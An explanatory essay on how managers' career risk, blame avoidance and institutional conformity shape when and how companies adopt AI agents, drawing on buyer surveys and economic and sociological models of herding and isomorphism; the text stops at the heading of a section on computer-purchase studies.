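# How career risk and institutional conformity shape the pace of enterprise AI adoption

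## Who approves a company's AI purchase, and what they stand to lose

Enterprise AI adoption is the process by which companies and public bodies buy AI systems, fit them into daily work and come to depend on them. Much of the money now goes to AI agents, which can carry out multi-step tasks and act on other software as well as answer questions. *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead* (2026), a Boston Consulting Group survey of 640 chief executives, found that their companies allocated an average of more than 30% of their AI investment for the year to agents.

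How quickly companies adopt AI agents depends on what the agents cost and how well they work, and may also depend on the people who approve the purchase. Those people face career risk, the chance that they will lose their job, pay or reputation over a decision, regardless of how it affects the firm. One response is blame avoidance, which means choosing the option that is easiest to defend if it fails, even when another would serve the firm better. That option is often the one similar organisations have already chosen, so fear of blame can also lead to conformity. Whether these pressures make companies adopt agents later, choose different ones or rush depends on who makes the decision and what they could lose.

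### From request to production

Suppose an insurer's claims department wants an agent that reads incoming claims, checks them against the policy and pays the small ones. The head of claims makes the request and has the most to gain, since the agent could shorten queues, lower costs and perhaps earn her a promotion. She needs money, so the first person who can refuse is the budget holder, usually her director or the finance chief. The firm judges that person on keeping to planned spending, and AI spending is hard to plan. In a survey of 300 procurement and supply chain leaders, 35% had received AI bills above budget, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Supply Chain Leaders Struggle to Keep up With AI Spend Control*. Levelpath, a procurement-software company, ran the survey for its *AI Tops Enterprise Buying Priorities Yet Takes the Longest to Buy*.

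If the budget holder agrees, the technology department runs a pilot, a limited test on, say, last year's claims. The chief information officer (CIO) can end the matter here with little personal risk, since no customer has seen anything go wrong. Some pilots go no further. Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying*, which draws on a survey of nearly 18,000 business buyers, reports that more than 60% had bought some form of trial and that just over a third planned to move to a full paid version with the same provider. Some of the rest will have signed with a competitor, so these figures don't show how many projects were abandoned. Trials are more common for large purchases. Forrester's (2026) release on the same research reports that 78% of buyers who spend $10 million or more run a trial first.

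The security review comes next. The chief information security officer asks what data the agent reads, which systems it can change, and whether a forged claim form could carry hidden instructions to it. Security chiefs get no bonus when claims go out faster, but they are held responsible if customer records leak. In Splunk's *The CISO Report* (2026), a survey of 650 security chiefs by a company that sells security software, 78% were concerned about their own liability for security incidents, up from 56% a year earlier. The question covered incidents of every kind, so AI cannot account for the whole rise, but 96% of those surveyed were also responsible for AI governance. Rose (2026), in *How Long Should an Enterprise Software Purchase Take?*, reports from the Levelpath survey that 58% of buyers had seen a security review delay or derail a purchase in the past year, more than named any other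 checkpoint.

The lawyers can also refuse a purchase or insist on conditions. They succeed by preventing disputes, and colleagues remember them for the clauses they left out. Public buyers talk about this stage more freely than companies do. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees of seven American cities. One described negotiating over whether the vendor would pay if residents sued the city for bias. The cities had to sign contracts before they could use paywalled systems, and three of the employees came to regret the terms once harms appeared. One city couldn't reach its vendor and discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

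At the insurer, the procurement manager runs the negotiation. This person gets credit for a good price and a clean process, takes the blame for overruns and irregular purchases, and can delay a contract that breaks the purchasing rules. The agent then needs approval for production, meaning live use on real claims with real money, usually from the CIO and the head of operations together, and sometimes from a risk committee. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, describes how the drug company MSD bases this decision on five levels of agency, set by how much the agent may do alone. Agents at the lower levels need only light approval, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go on to an architecture review and, where appropriate, testing. Failures become public in production, and many projects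 stall just before it. In Dataiku's *The 7 Career-Making AI Decisions for CIOs in 2026* (2026), 85% of 600 CIOs had seen AI projects delayed or stopped before production because nobody could adequately trace or explain what the system did.

The claims handlers have a veto that appears on no form. They can carry on working as before.

Plenty of AI is adopted without going through this approval process. In some of the cities, staff could buy anything under a set price with a purchasing card, and free tools needed no purchase at all. Some departments had to consult the technology office before buying software, while for others this was optional. Companies also have AI projects that bypass procurement. According to Rose, a quarter of the buyers in the Levelpath survey reported teams building AI tools without involving procurement. Price is a poor guide to risk, since even a free transcription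 tool can send confidential records outside the organization.

### One voice among several

The buying committee, the group of people who must consent to a purchase, is larger for AI. Forrester puts its average size at 14 members when the product includes generative AI features and seven when it does not. Supply & Demand Chain Executive reports that in the Levelpath survey, 58% of AI purchases involved seven or more people, compared with 43% of ordinary software purchases. In the same survey, AI purchases most commonly took 16 to 20 weeks, compared with seven to ten for ordinary software.

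A larger committee could approve fewer proposals. If each member, judging independently, would approve nine proposals in ten, a committee of seven that must be unanimous passes 48% of proposals, and a committee of fourteen passes 23%. Real committees reject fewer than this, because members talk to each other and attach conditions instead of refusing. A large committee also spreads the blame for a failure among more people. Forrester's buyers said larger groups lowered risk and made budget easier to secure. Adding members therefore adds vetoes but gives each member less reason to use one, so the net effect is not obvious.

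Forrester counts procurement professionals as decision-makers in 53% of buying cycles; in the rest they advise or process the purchase. Surveys disagree about who else decides. The research firm Futurum found that technical executives control 72% of AI purchasing decisions, including 25% held by chief technology officers. In BCG's survey, 72% of chief executives called themselves the main decision-maker on AI, twice the share of the year before. Both findings can hardly be true of the same companies, and executives probably overstate their own role. Two Dataiku surveys offer better evidence because they asked CIOs and chief executives about the same kind of event. In one, 62% of CIOs said their chief executive had questioned an AI vendor or platform decision of theirs in the past year. *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* reports that 67% of 900 chief executives admitted challenging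 such decisions by their CIO or others. Technology chiefs seem to make the choice, which chief executives then question. Procurement managers can slow the purchase and improve its terms, but a theory of AI adoption that rests on their timidity focuses on the wrong people.

The person accountable for a purchase may not be the one who chose it. Gartner (2026) found what it calls unhealthy conflict, such as overruled recommendations and clashing objectives, in 68% of technology buying teams. Of the initiatives with such conflict, 42% had a change in who was accountable for the goals. An executive who expects to change jobs before the results come in has less at stake in whether the purchase succeeds.

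### Why blame is lopsided

If the insurer's agent pays 4,000 fraudulent claims, the failure has a date and a cost, and the records show who approved the purchase. If the firm never buys the agent, it keeps paying claims at the old speed, and no single event prompts an inquiry into the savings it missed. That changes only when a competitor announces such savings and the board asks why its own firm has none.

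Survey data show some of this imbalance. *Execs Fear Ousting Due to Failed AI Projects* (Virtualization Review, 2025) reports on a 2025 Harris Poll survey of more than 800 senior data executives, conducted for Dataiku. In it, 46% said technology and data chiefs were the most likely to get credit for gains from AI, and 56% said they were the most likely to get blamed for losses. The ten-point gap is modest, and these figures don't measure how much credit or blame they would get. The survey also found that 80% thought an accurate AI decision that nobody could explain was riskier than a wrong one that somebody could. It sounds as if respondents want to be able to defend themselves, though a firm with no interest in anyone's career might also prefer errors it can trace and repair. Dataiku sells software for explaining AI decisions, so it has a commercial interest in this finding.

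The best measurement of blame avoidance comes from a survey unrelated to AI. *C. Y. A* (Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer, 2018) asked 950 managers in a large German public administration how many of their ten most important decisions of the past year were partly defensive, meaning that they had protected themselves at the expense of what was best for the organisation. The average was 2.5. Eighty per cent reported at least one, and 17% reported five or more. Managers whose teams responded to failure by looking for causes instead of culprits reported fewer, but this is a correlation in self-reported data from volunteers, and the researchers expected under-reporting. The most common motive in the managers' examples was avoiding conflict with colleagues or subordinates (35%), while yielding to pressure from superiors accounted for 19%. Career risk in the strict sense may therefore be the smaller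 part of defensive behaviour.

### A worked example

In an invented example, the insurer's AI agent has a 70% chance of making the firm $3 million and a 30% chance of losing it $1 million. The expected gain is 0.7 × $3m − 0.3 × $1m = $1.8 million, so a firm that makes many such bets should take this one. The manager who signs receives $10,000 if the agent succeeds but loses an expected $100,000 if it fails, for instance through a one-in-four chance of losing a job worth $400,000. The manager's expected payoff from signing is 0.7 × $10,000 − 0.3 × $100,000 = −$23,000, compared with zero from refusing, so the manager refuses.

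Once other insurers have bought the same agent, the manager can point to them if it fails, and the manager's expected loss from a failure drops to $20,000. The agent is no better than before, but the project is now worth $7,000 − $6,000 = $1,000 to the manager, who accepts it.

Finally, suppose the board demands AI, so that refusing a project would cost the manager $30,000 in pay and standing. The manager is offered a project with a 30% chance of gaining the firm $3 million and a 70% chance of losing it $2 million, which is an average loss of $0.5 million. Failure still costs the manager only $20,000, so the expected value of accepting is $3,000 − $14,000 = −$11,000. The manager approves the project because refusing would lose them more.

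The same payoffs give the lowest chance of success at which each party would accept a project that gains $3 million or loses $1 million:

| Who decides, and in what conditions | Lowest acceptable chance of success |
|---|---|
| The firm, going by the average outcome | 25% |
| The manager, when failing alone costs $100,000 | 91% |
| The manager, when peers have bought and failure costs $20,000 | 67% |
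| The manager, when failing alone costs $100,000 and refusing costs $30,000 | 64% |
| The manager, when failure costs $20,000 and refusing costs $30,000 | none: accepts even certain failure |

Board pressure partly corrects the caution of a manager who would fail alone. It lowers the threshold for approval from 91% to 64%, so the good project goes through. Pressure becomes harmful when managers are penalized for refusing but lose little by failing, because everyone shares the failure. A success bonus of about $43,000 instead of $10,000 would also get the manager to accept the original project, with no peers and no pressure. Some firms may be moving toward this kind of incentive, since 85% of the CIOs in Dataiku's survey expected their pay to depend on measurable AI outcomes.

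Three effects follow, and evidence about real companies has to distinguish them. The first is *delay*, in which managers wait for peers to go first and the firm forgoes $1.8 million projects in the meantime. If every manager waits, nobody sets the precedent. A long purchasing process does not prove that managers are waiting for peers, since a system with access to customer accounts may need 16 weeks of review.

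*Distorted choice* can occur with no delay at all, in which case it would appear in adoption statistics as a prompt purchase. Suppose the manager could choose between the unfamiliar agent and a popular one that has a 70% chance of gaining $1 million and otherwise loses $1 million. The popular agent is worth $0.4 million to the firm, which is $1.4 million less than the unfamiliar one. The manager still prefers it, because it is worth $1,000 to the manager personally and the unfamiliar agent is worth −$23,000.

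*Haste* is buying something that the firm should have refused or postponed. Artinger and colleagues distinguish defensive decisions from risk aversion, and cite investors before the 2008 crisis who bought what they thought was overpriced because everyone else was buying. For AI, the usual evidence of haste is the fear that executives report. Fortune (2025) covered a Dataiku survey in which 74% of 500 chief executives said they could lose their jobs within two years without measurable gains from AI. Dataiku's chief executive, Florian Douetteau, interpreted this as fear of "not doing enough". But the answer could reflect a motive for caution as well as for rushing, because buying an agent that fails produces no measurable gains, just as buying nothing does. In BCG's survey, which measured pressure more directly, 26% of British chief executives but only 3% of Indian ones said they felt pressed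 to act on AI or risk falling behind.

### "Nobody ever got fired for buying IBM"

A saying in the computer trade, "nobody ever got fired for buying IBM," has described this kind of distorted choice for half a century. IBM dominated the market for large business computers in the 1960s and 1970s. The saying's origin is uncertain. The earliest printed use in Barry Popik's *No one ever got fired for buying IBM/Microsoft/gold* is from a 1978 trade magazine, which already called it conventional wisdom. A Dallas newspaper in 1985 called it a 20-year-old adage, which would date it to the mid-1960s, but Popik lists no example from then. By 1995 a version with Microsoft had appeared. IBM's salesmen allegedly used the line against rival manufacturers, according to IPGlossary's *No one ever got fired for buying IBM [computers]*, though IBM apparently never put it in an advertisement. Some people credit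 Thomas J. Watson, the company's long-time head, but Horsfall (2018), in *In memorium*, a post to a computing-history mailing list, found no hard evidence for that.

Technology journalist Bill Bennett's *Risk-averse thinking deepened the CrowdStrike fiasco* gives two meanings for the saying that nobody ever got fired for buying IBM. The milder one is that IBM was the default, so its customers would succeed or fail together. The nastier one is that IBM executives pressed company chairmen to remove managers who favoured a competitor. The default makes a failed purchase less dangerous to a manager's career, while the threat makes it more dangerous to refuse IBM. Bennett compares this with the faulty CrowdStrike security update that disabled millions of Windows computers in 2024. He thought it unlikely that anyone lost a job for having bought from CrowdStrike or Microsoft, which is a plausible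 guess.

Repeating the saying that no one ever got fired for buying IBM does not make it evidence. Blame explains the saying only if firms judge buyers by the brand they chose instead of the result, as SMB IT Journal's *No One Ever Got Fired For Buying…* points out. But IBM's customers might equally have kept their jobs because the machines worked and the engineers came when called. Salesmen had a reason to spread the saying whether or not it was true, and competitors who lost sales had a reason to believe it. Telling these explanations apart requires records of what buyers chose, which economists began to analyse in the 1990s.

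## 1983 to 1995: two theories of why managers copy one another

Before economists had purchasing records to analyse, two groups of researchers had proposed reasons why managers buy what other managers buy. Sociologists, whose best-known paper on the subject appeared in 1983, argued that organisations grow alike because similarity helps them gain acceptance. Economists argued that individual managers may copy their peers elsewhere to protect their own reputations. The two theories often predict the same purchase, but they differ on who will buy first, who will wait, and whether copying requires fear.

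### Three routes to similarity

Institutional isomorphism is the process by which organisations in the same field come to resemble each other. A field includes a firm's competitors, suppliers, large customers, regulators and professional bodies. DiMaggio and Powell's *The iron cage revisited* (1983; reprint 2000) starts from the paradox that managers change their organisations for sensible reasons, yet the organisations become more alike. Harrison (2024), in *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, recounts that both men had seen this in their research. Paul DiMaggio had studied New England performance venues, which once staged both minstrel shows and readings from Shakespeare but later kept popular and elite culture apart. Walter Powell had studied publishing, where family firms with general lists became trade, scholarly or popular houses as large corporations bought them.

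Their paper describes three routes to similarity, which work under different conditions. *Artificial Intelligence as an Endogenous Mechanism of Institutional Isomorphism*, by Endacott and Leonardi, summarises *coercive* pressure as coming from political influence and cultural expectations. It is strongest where a firm depends on one funder or customer, and where a field does much of its business with the state. Suppose a maker of brake parts sells most of its output to one car manufacturer, which requires its suppliers to report defects through a particular AI inspection system. The supplier buys that system with little thought about whether a better one exists, and nobody there does so to protect a career.

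*Mimetic* pressure comes from uncertainty. Managers imitate when they don't understand which actions produce which results, when their goals are vague, and when they can see only a few models to follow. They tend to copy organisations that look successful. Suppose a regional bank wants an AI agent to answer complaints but has no agreed measure of a good answer. It buys the product that a larger, more profitable bank uses, though that bank's profits may have nothing to do with how it answers complaints.

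*Normative* pressure comes from the professions. Managers who took the same degrees, attend the same conferences and move between the same employers share an idea of competent work. This pressure is strongest where firms hire on academic credentials and where managers are active in professional associations. A hospital might recruit its technology chief from another hospital, and she might order the note-summarising software she used there because everyone she respects uses it. She may sincerely believe it is the only responsible choice, and she conforms before considering whether she could be blamed for a different one.

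In real cases, the three pressures occur together. Harrison describes the New York public television station WNET, which DiMaggio and Powell watched as it coped with cuts in government funding. The station faced coercive pressure, because it had reason not to upset its critics in Washington. It also hired consultants, who recommended replacing its many small autonomous departments with a more top-down structure like that of other broadcasters. Their advice combined professional norms with a model to imitate. An outside observer who saw only the new organisation chart could not have told which pressure produced it.

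Boxenbaum, in *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling*, points out that many later researchers treated isomorphism as a cause of diffusion, the spread of a practice across organisations. In the original theory, coercion, imitation and professional norms spread the practice, and organisations may become similar as a result. An explanation of why a company bought an AI agent therefore has to name the customer that demanded it, the competitor that the company copied or the profession that recommended it, rather than just cite "isomorphism". DiMaggio and Powell also did not claim that organisations always converge. Beckert (2010), in *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited*, cautions that they never meant to rank convergence above divergence.

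Endacott and Leonardi suggest that AI can also make firms more alike after they buy it. Software that learns from the data of many organisations selects practices that suit the average user, so firms that let it schedule meetings or draft letters may converge without copying one another. This is a plausible account of what happens after adoption, but it explains little about when a company adopts.

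### Adoption in name only

An organisation can also conform in appearance only, as John Meyer and Brian Rowan described in *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), six years before DiMaggio and Powell's paper. Outsiders expect a modern organisation to have certain things, such as a planning department or a safety office, and they give money and trust to organisations that have them. The people doing the daily work may find these things useless or even a hindrance. Meyer and Rowan argued that organisations often deal with this conflict by setting up the formal structure for outsiders, letting the work continue as before, and not inspecting the gap too closely. Sociologists call this separation of structure from work decoupling. Technology adoption is decoupled when a company announces or buys a system for the sake of appearance while daily work stays as it was.

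An insurer could appoint a head of AI, buy 5,000 licences and tell investors about both, while its claims handlers still process claims by hand. This is attractive to a manager under pressure from the board. In the earlier worked example, the manager had to either approve a risky project or suffer personally for refusing. Adopting AI in name only satisfies the board without deploying a live agent that could fail. The firm pays the licence fees and, less visibly, misses the gains it could have made by using the system.

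The line between real and nominal adoption is seldom sharp. Ansari, Fiss and Zajac (2010) distinguish *fidelity*, how closely the adopter follows the original practice, from *extensiveness*, how much of it the adopter takes on. An insurer that gives the agent to every claims team but removes its ability to pay claims has adopted it extensively but with low fidelity. One that runs it exactly as designed in a single office has adopted it with high fidelity but not extensively. Ansari and colleagues expect fidelity and extensiveness to depend on how well the practice fits the adopter's needs, objectives and structure, so a modified or partial version may be a sensible adjustment.

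This makes nominal adoption hard to identify early on. In the first year, a company that bought an agent for show and one that is struggling to fit an agent into its work will both report many licences and little change. They should diverge later, because only the second company wants to know how much its staff use the agent and why they avoid it, so it measures both.

### Early adopters, late adopters and the firefighters

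The best-known evidence that motives change as a practice spreads comes from American city government. In most cities in the late nineteenth century, politicians gave jobs to supporters and dismissed opponents, a system known as patronage. Civil service rules replaced patronage with hiring on merit, often by examination, and protected employees from political dismissal. In a paper also published in 1983, Pamela Tolbert and Lynne Zucker traced the spread of these rules between 1880 and 1935.

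Where a state required the reform, cities adopted it quickly whatever their circumstances, as one would expect under coercion. Elsewhere it spread slowly. In the early decades, larger cities and those with a larger middle class tended to adopt it sooner. Tolbert and Zucker took this as a sign that early adopters had practical problems to solve. In later decades, such characteristics predicted adoption less and less well. They concluded that civil service had by then become something a proper city was expected to have, and that late adopters sought legitimacy.

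The evidence for the second half of this argument is indirect. Tolbert and Zucker inferred that late adopters wanted legitimacy because the needs they had measured did not predict late adoption. An unmeasured need would have produced the same result. Anzia and Trounstine (2024), in *Civil Service Adoption in America*, found a possible source of such a need in city employees, who stood to gain secure jobs. In records on more than 1,000 cities, they used local branches of the firefighters' union as a sign that employees could press for what they wanted. Of the cities that had civil service by 1940, 51% had such a branch, compared with 19% of the others. After adjusting for size, population and region, Anzia and Trounstine estimate that a branch made civil service about 25 percentage points more likely. Comparing only cities in the same state reduces the estimate to 14 points.

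They don't present these figures as a causal effect, since civil service may also have made it easier for firefighters to organise. Still, the timing raises doubts about the legitimacy explanation. The firefighters' international union dates from 1918, and its branches multiplied in the same decades that Tolbert and Zucker's measures of need lost their predictive power. Some late adopters may have been responding to demands from organised staff.

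The two-stage account predicts that the first companies to buy AI agents will be those with long queues, repetitive work and errors that are easy to correct. These characteristics should matter less among later buyers. As the firefighters' case shows, a researcher who finds that measured needs no longer predict adoption should look for unmeasured reasons, such as a new sales discount or a group of employees who want the tool, before concluding that companies are buying agents just for appearances.

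### Keynes's remark and a model that explains it

In the sociologists' account, organisations conform, but individual managers risk very little. John Maynard Keynes's *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) had already described the personal risk to long-term investors who go against the market while overseen by a committee or board. If they succeed, they confirm the general belief that they are rash, and if they fail, they receive little mercy. Keynes wrote that worldly wisdom teaches that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally."

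Keynes did not explain why employers would judge people in this way. An employer who wants good decisions ought to reward those who turn out to be right, and it is not obvious why an error should be excused because others made it too. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, offered an explanation that does not assume employers are foolish. They showed that managers may imitate each other and ignore substantial private information to protect their standing in the labour market, because being wrong together harms a reputation less than being wrong alone. This behaviour is called reputational herding.

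*Reputational Herding* (Moreno de Barreda, 2011) works through the model step by step. The model is easy to apply to two insurers considering the same kind of claims agent. Their technology chiefs, A and B, are each equally likely to be able or less able, and neither the chiefs nor their future employers know which. The agent is equally likely to suit insurers or not.

Before deciding, each chief privately evaluates the agent. Suppose that an able chief's evaluation is right 70% of the time, while a less able chief's is no better than a coin toss. Two able chiefs' evaluations agree because they draw on the same evidence, both accurate and misleading. Less able chiefs' mistakes are unrelated. A decides first, in public, and B sees that decision before making his own. Finally, the truth about the agent becomes known, and employers revise their estimates of each chief's ability, which are all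 the chiefs care about in the model.

A has nobody to copy, so she follows her evaluation. It was bad, and she refuses. B can infer this from her refusal, but his own evaluation was good. As far as he knows the two evaluations are equally reliable, so they cancel out and leave an even chance that the agent works. What remains is how each result would make him look. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives these estimates if employers take B's decision as an honest report of his evaluation:

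| B's decision and how it turns out | Employers' estimate that B is able |
|---|---|
| Agrees with A, and both are right | 64% |
| Agrees with A, and both are wrong | 53% |
| Contradicts A, and is right | 47% |
| Contradicts A, and is wrong | 20% |

The lowest figure, 20%, is calculated as follows. If B contradicts A, they cannot both be able, because able chiefs would have agreed. That leaves three possibilities. The probability that B is able but unlucky and A is not able is 0.25 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.0375. The probability that A is able and B is not is 0.25 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.0875. The probability that neither is able is 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0625. These add up to 0.1875, so the probability that B is able is 0.0375 / 0.1875, or 20%.

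If B buys the agent, he can expect an average of 47% and 20%, or about 33%. If he copies A's refusal and employers believe the refusal reflects his own evaluation, he can expect about 58%. But employers will eventually realise that B would refuse whatever his evaluation showed. They then learn nothing from his refusal and leave their estimate at 50%. That is still better than 33%, so B refuses despite his good evaluation.

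Keynes's remark holds in this example, since failing together (53%) looks better than succeeding alone (47%). It no longer holds if an able chief's evaluations are right more than 75% of the time, but B still copies A, because his average from contradicting A is 33% at any level of accuracy.

Reputational herding can delay AI adoption or hasten it, depending on what the first manager happened to see. If A had bought the agent, B would have bought it too, even after a bad evaluation. Herding also destroys information. A third insurer that sees two refusals has the evidence of only one evaluation, and this is still true if twenty more chiefs copy the first two. Likewise, a long list of customers may be very little evidence of a product's quality.

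The model gives B no stake in the insurer's profits, though a large enough bonus for success would make him trust his own evaluation again. It also assumes that the truth about the agent always comes out, even if both insurers refuse it. In practice, employers may never find out what a rejected system would have done, which favours refusal more than the model does. Moreno de Barreda also notes that B could just as well do the opposite of A every time, since the theory requires only that his decision carry no information. The prediction that he copies depends on choosing the more natural of these two outcomes.

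### Copying when managers' mistakes have nothing in common

Scharfstein and Stein believed that their result depended on able managers making the same mistakes. Without that assumption, B's reputation in the example depends only on whether his own decision is right. Employers put the chance that he is able at 58% if he is right and 38% if he is wrong. If buying is equally likely to be right or wrong, he can expect an average of 48% whether he buys or refuses, so he has no reason to copy.

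Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Herd Behavior and Investment*, a 2000 comment on the original paper of the same title, showed that this indifference depends on the odds being even. Suppose the agent starts with a 55% chance of suiting insurers. A gets a good evaluation and buys the agent, then B gets a bad one. The two evaluations cancel out, leaving the chance at 55%. B now expects a reputation of 49% if he buys and 47% if he refuses, so he buys. If the agent earns an insurer $1 million when it works and loses $1.4 million when it does not, A was right to buy, because he had only a good evaluation to go on. B's purchase loses his firm $80,000 on average, and an owner who had seen both evaluations would have refused.

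Ottaviani and Sørensen proved that in a long enough line of managers, this kind of copying is certain to start at some point, whatever the starting odds. Their correction makes the theory more general, since it no longer needs any special link between managers' mistakes, but also harder to test. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch had shown that people with no reputation at stake will copy each other too. After enough others have made the same choice, the evidence implied by their choices outweighs anything one person can find out alone, and even an owner spending her own money does best to follow. Ottaviani and Sørensen call this statistical herding. In simple cases it produces exactly the same sequence of decisions as reputational herding, so researchers cannot tell the two apart from a record of who bought what and in which order.

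Their comment also shows that a manager who has private reason to believe in his own ability gains by standing out. In the example with shared mistakes, B would contradict A if he thought himself more than 67% likely to be able. If able managers' mistakes were independent, the threshold would be 52%. Chiefs with a long record, who know how good they are, should therefore copy less than newcomers. But standing out does not always help the firm. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that some managers with poor prospects contradict their predecessor only to look like managers who are confident in their ability.

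### Why an average manager turns down a better system

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, managers do not know their own ability. Zwiebel (1995), in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation*, assumed that managers know their ability but their employers do not. His managers choose between an industry standard and a better innovation, one that is at least as likely as the standard to reach any given level of performance. Zwiebel showed that most managers may still reject the innovation.

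The reason is how employers measure ability. A claims system's results depend on the manager and on luck, such as a storm or a change in the law. If every insurer uses the same system, the same luck affects them all, and a board can account for it by comparing its manager with the others. If its manager uses a different system, the board has no such comparison and cannot tell a bad manager from a good one whose system had a bad year.

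A simplified case shows which managers would object to an innovation. Suppose a board dismisses any manager whose measured ability falls below 40 on a scale of 100. With the standard system, the board's measurements of ability have a typical error (standard deviation) of 5 points. The innovation adds 3 points to everyone's results but raises the typical error to 20 points.

| Manager's true ability | Chance of dismissal with the standard system | Chance of dismissal with the innovation |
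|---|---|---|
| 30 | 98% | 64% |
| 50 | 2% | 26% |
| 90 | practically none | under 1% |

The weakest manager faces almost certain dismissal if the board measures ability accurately, and so gains from inaccurate measurement. The strongest is safe with either system and can take the extra 3 points. The average manager is good enough to keep the job as long as the board can tell, and so has the most to lose when measurement is less accurate. In Zwiebel's full model, too, managers of very high and very low ability are more likely to innovate than average ones.

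The sudden drop in pay at dismissal causes the distortion. If pay rose and fell smoothly with measured ability, an average manager would have little reason to care about accuracy, because lucky and unlucky errors would roughly even out. The model doesn't require a first mover or a sequence of imitation, only that most of the industry already uses one system. It therefore fits the old saying about IBM better than Scharfstein and Stein's model does, because the safe choice in that saying was a supplier that everyone already knew. The model also implies that the first companies to install a better system will include some of the best-run and some of the worst-run, so shareholders can infer little about a manager's quality from an early purchase.

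### Caution with no one to blame

All of this assumes that managers' interests differ from their firms'. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, derived much the same caution without that assumption. The manager in his model cares only about profit, does not mind risk and faces no penalty for failure, yet turns down proposals that look better than what the firm already has.

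The argument rests on regression to the mean. A proposal can look good because it is good or because the person who evaluated it made an error in its favour. Errors in both directions may be equally common overall, but among proposals that look unusually good, favourable errors are the more common. The manager should therefore mark such proposals down. Rasmusen's formula for the score at which a proposal becomes worth accepting is

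threshold = present value + (variance of evaluation errors ÷ variance of proposals' true values) × (present value − average proposal's value)

Suppose the firm's present system is worth 100 and the average proposal 90, and that both the evaluation errors and the proposals' true values have a standard deviation of 15. The ratio of variances is 1, so the threshold is 100 + 1 × (100 − 90) = 110. A proposal that scores 108 looks 8% better than the present system, but its true value is probably about 99, halfway between its score and the average proposal. If the standard deviation of the errors falls to 5, the threshold falls to 101. If it rises to 40, the threshold rises to 171, and a profit-seeking firm would reject a system that appeared 70% better than its own.

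The cost of installation calls for more caution than its size might suggest. Suppose the average proposal is worth 100, the same as the present system, and installing one costs 5. If errors are as large as before, a proposal that scores 106 has a likely true value of 103. After paying for installation, the firm would end up with 98, a loss of 2 instead of the gain of 1 implied by the score.

The fact that many AI pilots never reach production is weak evidence that managers are afraid, for the same reasons that apply to other rejected projects. When managers reject proposals that unbiased analysts rated above the present system, an outside observer may well suspect them of timidity. Rasmusen points out that the observer may never learn otherwise, since nobody discovers the true value of a rejected project. Some rejected projects will even succeed at other firms, which seems to confirm the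 suspicion. Yet a firm can be both highly cautious and highly innovative, as in one of Rasmusen's illustrations, where a firm investigates 200 ideas, finds 10 that look better than what it has, and adopts the 3 that pass its threshold.

Rasmusen notes that the argument works only if the firm knows what its present system is worth. An insurer that has never measured its own error rate in claims has no basis for marking down the agent's score alone. The present system must also be better than an average proposal. The argument can reverse if the firm can adopt a system, quickly learn its value and drop it again, because trying systems out then becomes an easy way to gather information, and some bias toward innovation may be right. Software on a monthly subscription comes closer to this than a machine tool does, although an agent with access to customers' money can do lasting harm in a month.

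The evidence that firms face this problem is mixed. Rasmusen cites a survey of finance officers at large American companies, 80% of whom thought investment proposals overstated revenue. About as many blamed inexperience (36%) as intent (37%). He also cites a World Bank review in which projects' average projected return rose from 17% in 1968 to 29% in 1980, while later estimates averaged 16%. But among 57 new products and processes at one large company, forecasts were too low about as often (25) as too high (26). This result is hard to reconcile with his prediction that adopted projects disappoint on average, though he suggests the strong growth of the 1960s may have made sound forecasts look pessimistic.

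Rasmusen's most useful result is that a leading firm should be more cautious about new systems than a firm that lags behind. The better a firm's present system, the less likely a new one is to be a real improvement, so the leader should demand a larger apparent advantage, investigate fewer proposals and adopt fewer of them. This assumes that both firms are equally good at finding and judging proposals and that neither affects the other's profits. A large, successful company that adopts AI late may simply have more to lose by replacing something that works.

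### Who goes first, who waits, and how to tell

The theories name different people as the first to adopt and the last.

| Source | Who adopts first | Who waits |
|---|---|---|
| DiMaggio and Powell, with Tolbert and Zucker | Organisations with a practical need, or under orders | Organisations with little need, until the lack of the technology looks odd |
| Scharfstein and Stein | A manager who decides early and has a good evaluation | Everyone, if the first manager refused; otherwise hardly anyone |
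| Zwiebel | The best and the worst managers | Managers of average ability |
| Rasmusen | Firms whose present systems are poor | Firms whose present systems are good |

Several of these predictions overlap. Weak managers often run firms with poor systems, so a struggling insurer that buys an agent early fits both Zwiebel's theory and Rasmusen's. The behavior of its successful rivals is more informative, because Rasmusen expects them to wait, while Zwiebel expects their most capable managers to buy.

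A cleaner comparison is between hired managers and owner-managers, who cannot lose their jobs over a purchase. If both groups adopt at the same time when their firms and the products on offer are similar, career risk probably matters little, and noisy evaluations or learning from others can explain the caution. If hired managers wait longer, or favour the best-known supplier more, career risk becomes the likelier explanation. The comparison is never perfect, because owner-managed firms are usually smaller and buy simpler systems.

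Published test results would help to distinguish managers who copy other buyers to learn about a product from those who copy so that they won't be alone if it fails. Once other buyers' evaluations are public, the first group should stop caring how many have bought the product, but the second will still care. A sociologist would also expect the kind of customer to matter. Managers who copy to gain acceptance should follow prestigious organisations, even those whose needs are quite different from their own.

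Better evaluations also have different effects in each account. In Rasmusen's, a more accurate pilot should by itself lead to earlier adoption. It may not change the behavior of Scharfstein and Stein's second manager, who already has a good evaluation and ignores it. In Zwiebel's account, the employer needs the accurate measurement, because a better forecast of the system's results won't help the average manager if the board still cannot separate his contribution from luck.

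The best evidence for the sociologists' theory is how a company uses a system after buying it. A company that buys for appearance has no reason to use the system much, whereas managers in the economists' theory want the agent to work, because a failure still counts against them to some degree. Tingling and Parent later argued that imitation can override evaluation when organisations select technology, but one would also want to observe how organisations use what they select. Purchasing records, including those for computers, show which brand a buyer chose and when, and rarely show whether anyone used the product.

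## 1992 to 2010: studies of computer purchases test the theories

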